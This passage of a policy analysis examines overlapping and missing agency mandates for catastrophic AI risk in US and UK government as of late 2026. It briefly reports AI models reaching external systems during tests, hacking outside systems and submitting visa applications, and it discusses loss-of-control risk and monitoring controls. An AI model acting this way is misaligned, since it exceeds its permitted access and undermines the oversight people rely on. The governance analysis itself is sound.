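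The arithmetic can be impressive. Suppose six agencies could each catch a dangerous model, and each misses it 20% of the time for reasons unrelated to the others. The chance that all six miss it is

0.2⁶ = 0.000064, or 0.0064%.

Now add a 5% chance of something that defeats all six at once, such as false test results from the company on which they all rely. The chance of total failure becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.0501, or just over 5%.

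That is about 780 times higher. Two agencies facing the same common cause would fail together 8.8% of the time, so adding four more would lower the figure by less than four percentage points. No number of additional agencies could bring it below 5%. Independent information would reduce the risk much more. If one of the six agencies had its own access to the model and the false results could not mislead it, the chance that all six fail would drop to about 1%.

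The calculation also assumes that an agency tries equally hard regardless of how many others there are. In the volunteer's dilemma, agencies hold back more often in larger groups. If each of two agencies holds back 20% of the time, the chance that none acts in a group of six is 14.5%, compared with 0.0064% if each still held back only 20% of the time.

### Backups that weaken one another

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. In his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan acknowledged that leaders need to be seen to act after a disaster, but warned that more guards could make a site less secure. One of them might be working with attackers. Guards might also shirk because they count on their colleagues, and managers who feel well protected might take greater risks.

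The effect of adding guards depends on how much it makes each guard shirk. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's illustration, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also starts at 75% but has each additional guard reduce individual effectiveness by a proportion instead. These assumptions give the following results for the whole force.

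| Number of guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition cuts individual effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts it by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considered the proportional version more plausible, since many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, but he noted that no public data showed how strong the effect was. Extra guards might even make each one more effective, because some guards at American nuclear plants said they would run from an attack they had no hope of defeating. A small regulator that expects to lose any dispute with an AI company might likewise do more if it had allies. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. However, a simulation cannot measure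 how strong the effect is at real facilities, and agencies may not shirk at the same rate as guards.

Whether duplication helps may also depend on what the agencies want. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a politician who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own policies or effort, and may disagree with her. Duplication can help her when their aims differ from hers. It helps less if even one agency has aims close to hers, because the agencies may leave the work to one another, and several can then do worse than one. She may not need duplication at all if she can take the job away from an agency that performs badly.

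Ting's result suggests that a government trying to prevent an AI catastrophe should rely on one committed safety body if it has one. A second check is more useful where the only candidates are ministries that mainly want to promote AI. But politicians often cannot tell in advance which kind of agency they have.

Duplication also makes it harder to know who should answer for a failure. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces the conventional view to Herman Finer, who argued in 1941 that ministerial responsibility depends on clear lines of command. A government can keep those lines and still have a second check, as the United States does in aviation with separate crash investigators.

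### Overlaps and gaps in the same system

Much of the overlap between agencies comes from the way legislatures write laws. Freeman and Rossi give several reasons why Congress divides authority. Committees want a share of any new field for the agencies they oversee. Lawmakers with different aims may compromise by empowering two agencies, each of which favours one aim. Congress can also assign authority law by law until it has created an arrangement that nobody would vote for as a whole.

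In a 2006 article, and again in *Designing Agencies*, Gersen separated two choices a legislature makes. It decides whether to give authority to one agency or several, and whether to cover all of a problem or only part. Overlap means several agencies have authority over the same matter, and underlap means none does. One law can produce both, for example by giving three agencies power over AI-assisted hacking and no agency power over a system that escapes its developer's control.

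Vague laws make it hard to tell whether agencies' powers overlap or leave a gap, since if it is unclear whether two agencies have a power, neither may have it. Gersen suggests that Congress might leave a boundary vague on purpose, so that agencies develop expertise and compete for the authority. This only works if the agencies want that authority. An agency that doesn't can use the same vagueness to avoid regulating, as the FDA did when it long denied having authority over tobacco.

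Freeman and Rossi prefer the term "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy", because agencies that share a field seldom do exactly the same work. Some have nearly the same function, such as the two American antitrust enforcers. Others each cover a different product, or have different missions but must cooperate on a task such as border security. A law may also require several agencies to approve one project, which gives each of them a veto.

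American financial regulation before 2010 had both overlaps and gaps. Five federal agencies divided the work by sector, and critics called the arrangement duplicative. Yet it left some non-bank institutions unregulated and did not address the risks posed by new financial conglomerates. In 2010 Congress created a council of regulators, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, to oversee risks to the whole system, but left most existing agencies in place. A sectoral approach to AI could fail in the same way, with several regulators checking how a bank uses a model and none responsible for the model itself.

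Merging agencies is the obvious remedy, but Freeman and Rossi consider it rarely feasible politically. They turn instead to methods of coordination:

- One agency consults another before it acts. In a weak version it may ignore the advice, and in the strongest it needs the other's consent.
- Agencies sign an agreement dividing the work or sharing information.
- Agencies write a policy or a rule together.
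- The president coordinates them through White House offices and regulatory review.

These tools suit different problems. A consent requirement might stop a ministry from acting alone to approve a dangerous use of AI, but it would work poorly in an emergency when officials had to shut down a system within hours. Coordination can close a gap only if at least one agency has powers broad enough to cover it.

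### Competition for the attractive parts

The two families of theory are compatible if agencies want some parts of a risk more than others. A new task is attractive to an agency when it brings money or prestige, suits the skills and mission of existing staff, and carries little risk of blame. The forests gave Pinchot's agency land to manage and suited its foresters, who already believed in conservation. The FBI had much less to gain from taking on organised crime. The table applies the same reasoning to AI. Its entries are predictions based on incentives, not findings about any government.

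| Part of the risk | Attractions | Drawbacks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against AI-assisted cyber attacks | Existing staff and budgets, frequent attacks on which to show results | Some blame for breaches | Several agencies claim it |
| Testing frontier models | Prestige and scarce expertise, with no need to compel anyone | Blame for a missed danger | Agencies compete, or one becomes the recognised expert |
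| Stopping a release | Prominence during a crisis | Blame for lost growth if the danger was false, or for a catastrophe if the agency did not act | Agencies avoid it, and the national leader decides when alarm is high |
| Planning for loss of control | Little beyond specialist prestige | No similar past event, no measure of success, a need for powers over other departments | No agency claims it |

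Together, the theories therefore predict that several agencies will take on the attractive tasks and none will take on the unattractive ones. Evidence against this would include an agency fighting for responsibility for loss of control before any disaster, or several agencies neglecting cyber defence despite ample money and staff. The prediction is only useful if researchers decide how attractive each task is before looking at who took it. Otherwise any pattern would fit, since a task could be called attractive just because an agency wanted it.

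The pattern may also change. Maor's work suggests that new evidence of serious harm could make a neglected task valuable to an agency's reputation. A large appropriation for loss-of-control planning would also give agencies a reason to compete for it.

### Telling a gap from an overlap

A gap and an overlap can look alike from outside, because in both cases nobody may act. An analyst can tell them apart by picking a specific job, such as ordering a company to shut down a dangerous model within hours, and checking which officials have the duty or power to do it under statutes and executive orders. If no official has the power, there is a legal gap. If several have it, their legal powers overlap, but there is still a gap in practice when each waits for another to act.

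Agencies' own statements help to show whether there is a gap or an overlap. A denial of jurisdiction is good evidence that an agency will not act, but weaker evidence that it lacks the power, as the EPA case showed. Disputes over jurisdiction suggest overlap. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes a federal court fight between two American regulators, one for energy and one for commodity trading, over which had jurisdiction. It would also suggest overlap if two agencies demanded the same information from a company. If a company had an urgent warning and no office was obliged to receive it, that would suggest a gap.

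Membership of a task force alone shows very little, since ten departments can attend the same meetings without any of them having staff or money for the job. Records of an exercise or a real incident are more useful because they can show why officials didn't act. If officials thought they had the power to act but chose to wait, naming a lead may be enough. If they looked for a power and found none, the government needs a new law.

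## How frontier AI responsibilities are divided in the US executive branch

As of early December 2026, no federal statute makes any agency responsible for catastrophic AI risk as a whole. Agencies' duties in this area come mostly from presidential orders, which have changed several times since 2023. Their powers come from older statutes on exports, weapons, computer networks and consumer protection.

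### Commerce's early lead

In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models and share what they learned about the risks. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

President Biden moved towards regulation on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures for the finished model and its safety test results. The order also gave tasks to dozens of other agencies, and a White House council coordinated them.

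Under this order, Commerce came closer to being responsible for the risk than any agency has since. It had a duty and a legal right to information, but it could not stop a model's release. The arrangement was also fragile. In September 2024 the department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it.

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided AI model testing among agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, would test models with the companies' consent. It would check, among other things, whether a model could act maliciously on its own, which is close to loss of control. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the Energy Department would run classified tests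 for nuclear risks.

A month later the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The institute chaired it, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. They planned to pool their expertise on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats. The taskforce could coordinate tests but had no power to make companies hand over their models.

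President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting requirement. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name and made it the companies' main point of contact in government for testing. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks "such as" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The words "such as" allow tests for loss of control, but the institute could leave them out if it read its mandate narrowly. Lutnick also asked it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, so it now both tests their models and defends their interests abroad.

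The administration's wider AI strategy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, was mostly about growth. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists the plan's three immediate roles for government as accelerating innovation, building infrastructure and making American technology the foundation of AI worldwide. The plan also asked Commerce's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

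### What each department holds

The table shows the main federal bodies as of early December 2026. The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.

| Body | Main role in frontier AI risk | Legal basis | Power over an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: NIST and its testing centre, CAISSI | Tests models and writes voluntary standards | NIST's founding statute, as amended, and the Secretary's 2025 instructions | None, works by agreement |
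| Commerce: BIS | Controls exports of advanced chips and other technology | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Can block exports and punish violations |
| War, including the NSA | Defends military systems and decides which models count as covered frontier models | A 1990 presidential directive on national security systems, and the order of 2 June 2026 | Leverage as a customer |
| Homeland Security: CISA | Defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure | A 2018 act and the June order | None over a model's release, can bind civilian agencies |
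| Treasury | Coordinates the repair of software flaws and watches for threats to the financial system | The June order and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | Little, its powers concern banks and foreign sanctions |
| Energy and its nuclear laboratories | Expertise in nuclear weapons and large-scale computing | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Can protect nuclear secrets |
| State | Negotiates with other governments and licenses arms exports | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 | Only over exports of military items |
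| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Protects consumers and competition | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | Can demand reports and sue over unfair or deceptive conduct |
| White House science, cyber and security offices | Advise the president and coordinate agencies | Acts of 1976, 2021 and 1947 | None |

BIS and the FTC have the strongest legal powers over a developer, but neither has a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but the statute behind it is still in force, so Commerce could write another. Export controls limit who abroad can get a technology, so they would do little about a model that escaped human control on servers in the United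 States.

The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It did this in January 2024, when it asked five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their investments and partnerships. It can also sue companies whose public promises mislead consumers. It has often done so over privacy, and it could try the same argument on a broken promise about safety testing. But a lawsuit would usually come after the harm, and the commission's staff are mostly lawyers and economists with little experience evaluating frontier models.

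Responsibility is clearer for AI that the government itself uses. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. It keeps "commanders, directors, and agency heads" accountable for meeting its obligations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). His order on frontier models, signed the same month, contains no comparable provision for models that private companies build.

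### The order of 2 June 2026

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), is the main current source of federal duties on frontier models. It gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director).

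Commerce led this field in 2023, but the June order only requires the three officials to consult it, through the director of NIST. They must also consult the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The order does not require the consent of any of them. Giving the NSA the central role made practical sense because the agency knows classified hacking techniques that Commerce's testers may not, and Biden's memorandum had already assigned it classified cyber testing.

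The benchmark is for identifying "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting several listed officials, none of them from Commerce or Treasury. The phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. In each case one named official has the final decision, which makes this the clearest assignment of responsibility in the order.

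The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, or one that deceived its developers, would fall below the threshold if it had no unusual skill at hacking. The order names neither the Energy Department nor the Department of Health and Human Services, although it allows the three lead officials to coordinate with other agencies as appropriate.

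Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. This limited release may come before a public one. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* reports that an earlier version had a 90-day window. Trump delayed signing it in May because he worried that the wait would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

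The order imposes no penalty on developers that decline to take part, and designation creates no duty for developers that participate. If officials found that a model was extremely dangerous, the order would give them no power to delay its release. They could still warn other agencies or appeal to the company.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using the order as a legal basis for licensing, but it does not stop Congress from creating a licence. The clause is therefore narrower than the bar on such requirements that SOFX describes. A separate clause leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact, so BIS keeps its export powers.

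Much of the rest of the order concerns defence against hackers. Treasury leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair; participation is voluntary for companies. CISA issues binding instructions to civilian agencies and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The criminal statutes the order lists generally require a person to have acted knowingly or with intent, which would be hard to prove if a model broke in without anyone's instruction.

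Senator Warner's office blamed the outages of November 2026 partly on botched patches. By then, Treasury had a duty to coordinate patching, and the order had given it until early July to form the clearinghouse. But it had no duty to find out whether rushed patches had caused a run of failures across banks, airlines and software companies.

The order provides no new money and depends on "the availability of appropriations". This is a particular problem for CISA, which has lost nearly a third of its workforce. The order makes CISA responsible for the instructions to agencies and jointly responsible for the benchmark and the framework, and gives it a role in the clearinghouse and grant decisions. The order also directs the government's personnel office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, but CISA would have to hire a great many of them to replace the staff it has lost.

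### The August framework

Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026, around the order's deadline, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not made it public. The order classifies the benchmarking process. There is good reason to keep hacking tests secret, because a published test would help attackers and let developers train their models to look safe. The order does not classify the framework, which covers matters such as how a company requests a review and how the government protects that company's trade secrets.

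Keeping the framework secret weakens accountability, even if the framework is sound. Without seeing the text, outsiders cannot tell which agency a company should contact, what happens if the NSA and CISA disagree, or whether a developer has done what it agreed to do. Members of Congress can ask for the text privately, but Warner and four other senators complained in 2026 that the administration's oversight was opaque.

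### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signing followed several incidents in which the companies' models had reached external systems during tests. Anthropic alone had reported four.

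The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
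- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers more types of risk than the June order. Its controls cover biological and chemical threats and a model's own unintended behaviour, while the government's benchmark covers only cyber capability. But the reports go to the company's board, and the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Mascellino's account of the four layers includes no step that would require anyone to tell a federal agency about a dangerous fault that an auditor found.

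Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves room for later laws or regulations, much as the 2023 commitments did.

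On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. The change of name gave no agency new duties over frontier models, though the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents it as the start of a new era. For now, the new term has the same statutory definition as the old one, and the science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

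### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on social media. According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

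Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members. None of these eight people comes from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, which house the testing centre, the nuclear laboratories and CISA respectively. Those departments could still contribute staff or advice.

Trump tasked the Force with coordinating federal efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. These aims can conflict when caution would slow a company down. Clayton had already indicated how he might weigh them when he said, after the accord's signing, that the consensus on national security was that American leadership in AI mattered most.

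The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day deadline for its report. The report, due in about mid-February 2027, is supposed to set out the risks and opportunities of AI and determine the federal government's responsibility. The administration has therefore treated the question of who is responsible as unsettled.

At the meeting the members also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the report will cover threats to computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological risks and dual-use technologies, and "model control and accountability". The last topic comes closest to loss of control. The study could lead to a mandate, but it does not make anyone responsible for acting if a model escapes control before the study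 is finished.

Some of the work already has named leaders. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and that Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and similar problems. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders responded by warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

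It is unclear how they would enforce that warning. Trump had not said what powers the Force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. A president cannot create new power over private companies by himself, so the Force has to rely on its members' agencies. Ferguson could ask the FTC to demand information from a company. The Department of War can buy from other companies instead. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including parts of the NSA's work, but his office does not regulate AI developers.

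The Force does improve answerability. Clayton clearly leads it, only the chief of staff sits between him and the president, and Congress can call him to testify about his work as intelligence director. If a catastrophe happened in 2027, he would be the obvious person to question, but he could reply that nobody had given him the power to prevent it.

The White House may also be increasing its control over the field in less formal ways. CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, which would further weaken the separation between Commerce's testers and the president's staff.

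### The five tests applied to three risks

The next table applies the tests of ownership to the federal government in early December 2026.

| Test | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the Attorney General each have part of it | Health and agriculture officials regulate dangerous pathogens, and CAISSI tests models | No explicit duty, though CAISSI could read its remit to include testing |
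| Authority | Officials can order repairs to federal systems and prosecute attackers, but the June order gives no power to delay a release | Officials can inspect laboratories that hold listed pathogens, but have no similar power over models | Only general or emergency powers that Congress wrote for other purposes |
| Money | Established cyber agencies, but deep staff cuts at CISA | Established biodefence programmes, but nothing new in the June order | No dedicated budget announced |
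| Information | Up to 30 days' early access if the developer agrees | Testing if the developer agrees | Company disclosures, with a federal reporting system still under construction |
| Answerability | The NSA's director for designations, with other duties shared | No single official | Clayton for coordination, nobody for prevention |

Cyber misuse comes closest to having a single responsible agency, although duties are spread across agencies. For biological misuse, a 2002 act has the health and agriculture departments regulate laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, so a would-be attacker faces controls on materials even if a model supplies the instructions. But neither department's mandate covers what people can learn from AI companies' general-purpose models.

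Loss of control has the weakest entries in almost every row of the table. If officials wanted to order an American company to shut down a runaway model within hours, the FTC would have to go to court. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. He can close communications facilities under a 1934 act, but only in a war or when war threatens. The Energy Secretary can issue emergency orders to protect the electricity grid under a 2015 law written with attacks and solar storms in mind. A government lawyer might find a way to argue that one of these powers applies, particularly if the model was already attacking the grid, but that would take time officials might not have. The present arrangement depends on the company agreeing to shut the model down, which it might well do.

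This pattern matches the prediction that agencies would crowd into cyber defence and leave loss of control alone. It supports the theories only modestly, because the president assigned most of these duties and the June order does not show which ones agencies had sought or resisted. A simpler explanation may be that officials started with cyber attacks because they could measure that danger. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, released confidentially in April 2026, had already proved able to find critical software flaws.

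The Force fits the theory that leaders take over a problem once it becomes prominent. Trump created it within a week of an accord that Basu describes as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The response is also consistent with the weaker prediction about shocks, since it includes no power to compel companies.

### The argument over voluntary coordination

The administration argues that rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. The June order opens by crediting the country's lead in AI to its companies' talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's policies overreaching and harmful. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*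 (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing of the accord, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

There is also a safety argument for releasing models quickly. A model that can find software flaws helps defenders repair them, so holding it back leaves hospitals and banks exposed for longer. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, called AI systems the most powerful tools yet for strengthening the country's computer security. The argument is a serious objection to long reviews of models with cyber capabilities. It is much weaker for loss of control, because giving more people access to a model that its developer cannot reliably direct does little to help anyone defend against it.

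Voluntary arrangements can also draw on expertise the government lacks. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective. He expects Clayton to encourage the companies to form a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces standards for its members. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers.

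Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join the authority, and the commission must approve most of its rules. An AI company, by contrast, can decline to sign the accord or stop complying with it, and no federal agency reviews the accord's standards. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen also notes that the brokers' body has thousands of members and public-interest directors on its board, which makes it harder for a few firms to control. "No one will trust the six AI companies", he writes, if they alone decide what safety means and who judges it. He expects the Force to consider whether the government needs new legal powers over any such organisation.

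Critics also doubt that companies will volunteer information when disclosure would hurt them most. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed embarrassing incidents in 2026, but the Force's leaders also warned companies about late notification. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company that dismissed its staff's warnings might not have passed them to the government either.

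Some supporters of self-regulation also have reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Much of the disagreement is about what officials should be able to do when a company refuses to allow a test. The administration accepts that they may have to rely on persuasion, because it thinks a mandatory review would do more harm than it prevented. Its critics think a refusal is when the government most needs the power to require a test.

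## The UK's sectoral regulators and its central function for monitoring AI risk

As of early December 2026, no British statute makes any public body responsible for catastrophic AI risk as a whole. Since 2023, Conservative and Labour governments have followed a sectoral approach, leaving AI to the regulators that already supervise particular industries or fields of law. They also assigned a team of civil servants, called the central function, to watch for risks that fall in the gaps between those regulators' remits.

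### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, with five principles for regulators to apply to AI:

- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably and resist attack.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its results.
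- Fairness: systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should make clear who oversees a system.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The principles had no statutory force, so a regulator could apply them only by using powers Parliament had already given it for other purposes. The Institute for Government noted that ministers expected to strengthen and clarify the regulators' mandates once Parliament had time.

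The main regulators were the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; Ofcom, which covers telecoms, broadcasting and online safety; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

The government mainly argued that the danger of an AI system depends on its use. A model that summarises meeting notes needs different rules when a hospital uses it to suggest drug doses, and the MHRA knows more about medicine than a general AI regulator would. Ministers also wanted speed, since a regulator can revise its guidance in months while a new statute may take years. They thought a separate AI regulator would duplicate or contradict the work of existing ones.

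The government defended this approach again in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a consultation on the white paper. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which wrote the response and led on AI at the time, argued that legislating before officials understood the risks would leave the country "unable to adapt quickly" to new ones. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the approach, which placed no new legal duties on them.

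In the same document, ministers conceded that highly capable general-purpose models are hard to fit into a context-based framework. They set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that build such models, and accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate. They said they would legislate when they were confident it was right.

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of those companies. It had not introduced such a law by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power.

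### What the regulators have done

According to *AI regulation in the UK*, an early 2026 survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, the white paper envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, but Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 later encouraged them to promote AI innovation in their sectors. That gave regulators two missions that can conflict, like the Federal Aviation Administration's missions to regulate and encourage commercial space flight.

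The FCA took a particularly relaxed view. Its chief executive said it would "not come after you every time something goes wrong", and it had taken no enforcement action over AI. The MHRA treats AI as a medical device if it has a medical purpose, and runs a scheme for testing such products. Ofcom was more forceful, fining the operator of an AI site that produced fake nude images and opening an investigation into the use of the Grok chatbot on X.

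The CMA came closest to examining the structure of the frontier companies. From December 2023 it investigated five partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. It decided that it lacked jurisdiction for an in-depth review of four of them, and it cleared the fifth. These were competition investigations, so even an in-depth review would not have examined whether a model was dangerous.

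This record largely fits Wilson's prediction that agencies interpret a new subject in terms of their existing work. One partial exception is the ICO, which has sought assurances directly from the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. But it asked how they protect personal information, its usual concern. None of the regulators' work that Bird & Bird surveyed was about a model escaping its developer's control.

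Four of the regulators, the CMA, the ICO, the FCA and Ofcom, coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In October 2025 it asked businesses about the difficulties of using AI agents. The forum could help regulators agree on how their rules apply to one product, but it does not add to their legal powers. It also does not include the energy and medicines regulators.

### The central function

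The white paper proposed the central function to make the regulators' work consistent and deal with gaps between them. In February 2024 DSIT announced that it had set up the function and was recruiting a multidisciplinary team to assess and monitor risks across sectors.

The team's main project was a register of AI risks across the economy, and DSIT planned to consult regulators, academics and companies on it. A risk register usually lists each risk with its likelihood, its severity and the body that manages it. If no official could name the body that manages loss of control, the team would have found a mandate gap. DSIT also planned a steering committee of government and regulator representatives, and a way of evaluating the whole framework.

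The government also promised to analyse whether regulators needed new powers. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the Commons science committee welcomed this but pointed out that a general election would come before any law to fill the gaps.

At first, the function mostly produced guidance. DSIT published advice on applying the five principles and asked regulators to set out their approach to AI by 30 April 2024. The CMA, the MHRA and the energy regulator, Ofgem, were among those that published theirs that year. It is unclear whether the team finished the risk register or the gap analysis, or whether either led to a change in any regulator's powers.

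The team's size is also unclear. DSIT announced £10 million for the regulators to share and spend on their own AI skills. In early 2024, a House of Lords committee called for "speedier resourcing" of the central teams, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. This suggests that recruitment was slow.

Even a well-staffed central function would have had limited effect, because its job was to monitor and advise. It had a version of the duty that a risk owner needs, without the authority. It could tell ministers that no regulator covered a risk, but it could not order a regulator to take on the work or make a company disclose anything.

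The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". This suggests that the central function had not become the coordinator that the white paper described. The committee, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, was mainly concerned with privacy, discrimination and people's ability to get redress, and its finding is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

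### An AI model and a power failure

A hypothetical blackout shows how the regulators' powers relate to each other. A company that runs regional power lines uses an AI agent, built on an American developer's frontier model, to redirect electricity around faults. During a storm, the agent misreads a fault, disconnects healthy lines and leaves several cities without power for two days.

Ofgem would begin with the grid operator, which needs a licence under the Electricity Act 1989. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking licence conditions. After a blackout on 9 August 2019 cut off more than a million customers, two power generators each paid £4.5 million into Ofgem's redress fund. Cyber security regulations from 2018 require operators to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents.

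Using AI would not excuse the operator. According to Bird & Bird, Ofgem considers its existing rules suitable for AI and published extra guidance in May 2025 on how licensees should oversee it. Ofgem had not taken any enforcement action specifically about AI. It does not license AI developers, and a developer does not need an energy licence to sell a general-purpose model to an electricity company.

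| Body | What it could do about the operator | What it could do about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ofgem and the energy department | Enforce licence conditions and cyber security rules, with fines | Very little, unless the developer itself comes under those rules |
| Health and Safety Executive | Prosecute if the company exposed people to avoidable danger | Possibly prosecute, if a court accepted that the model was equipment supplied for use at work |
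| ICO | Act on a misuse of personal data | Act on a misuse of personal data, or perhaps on poor security if the model counts as a cloud service |
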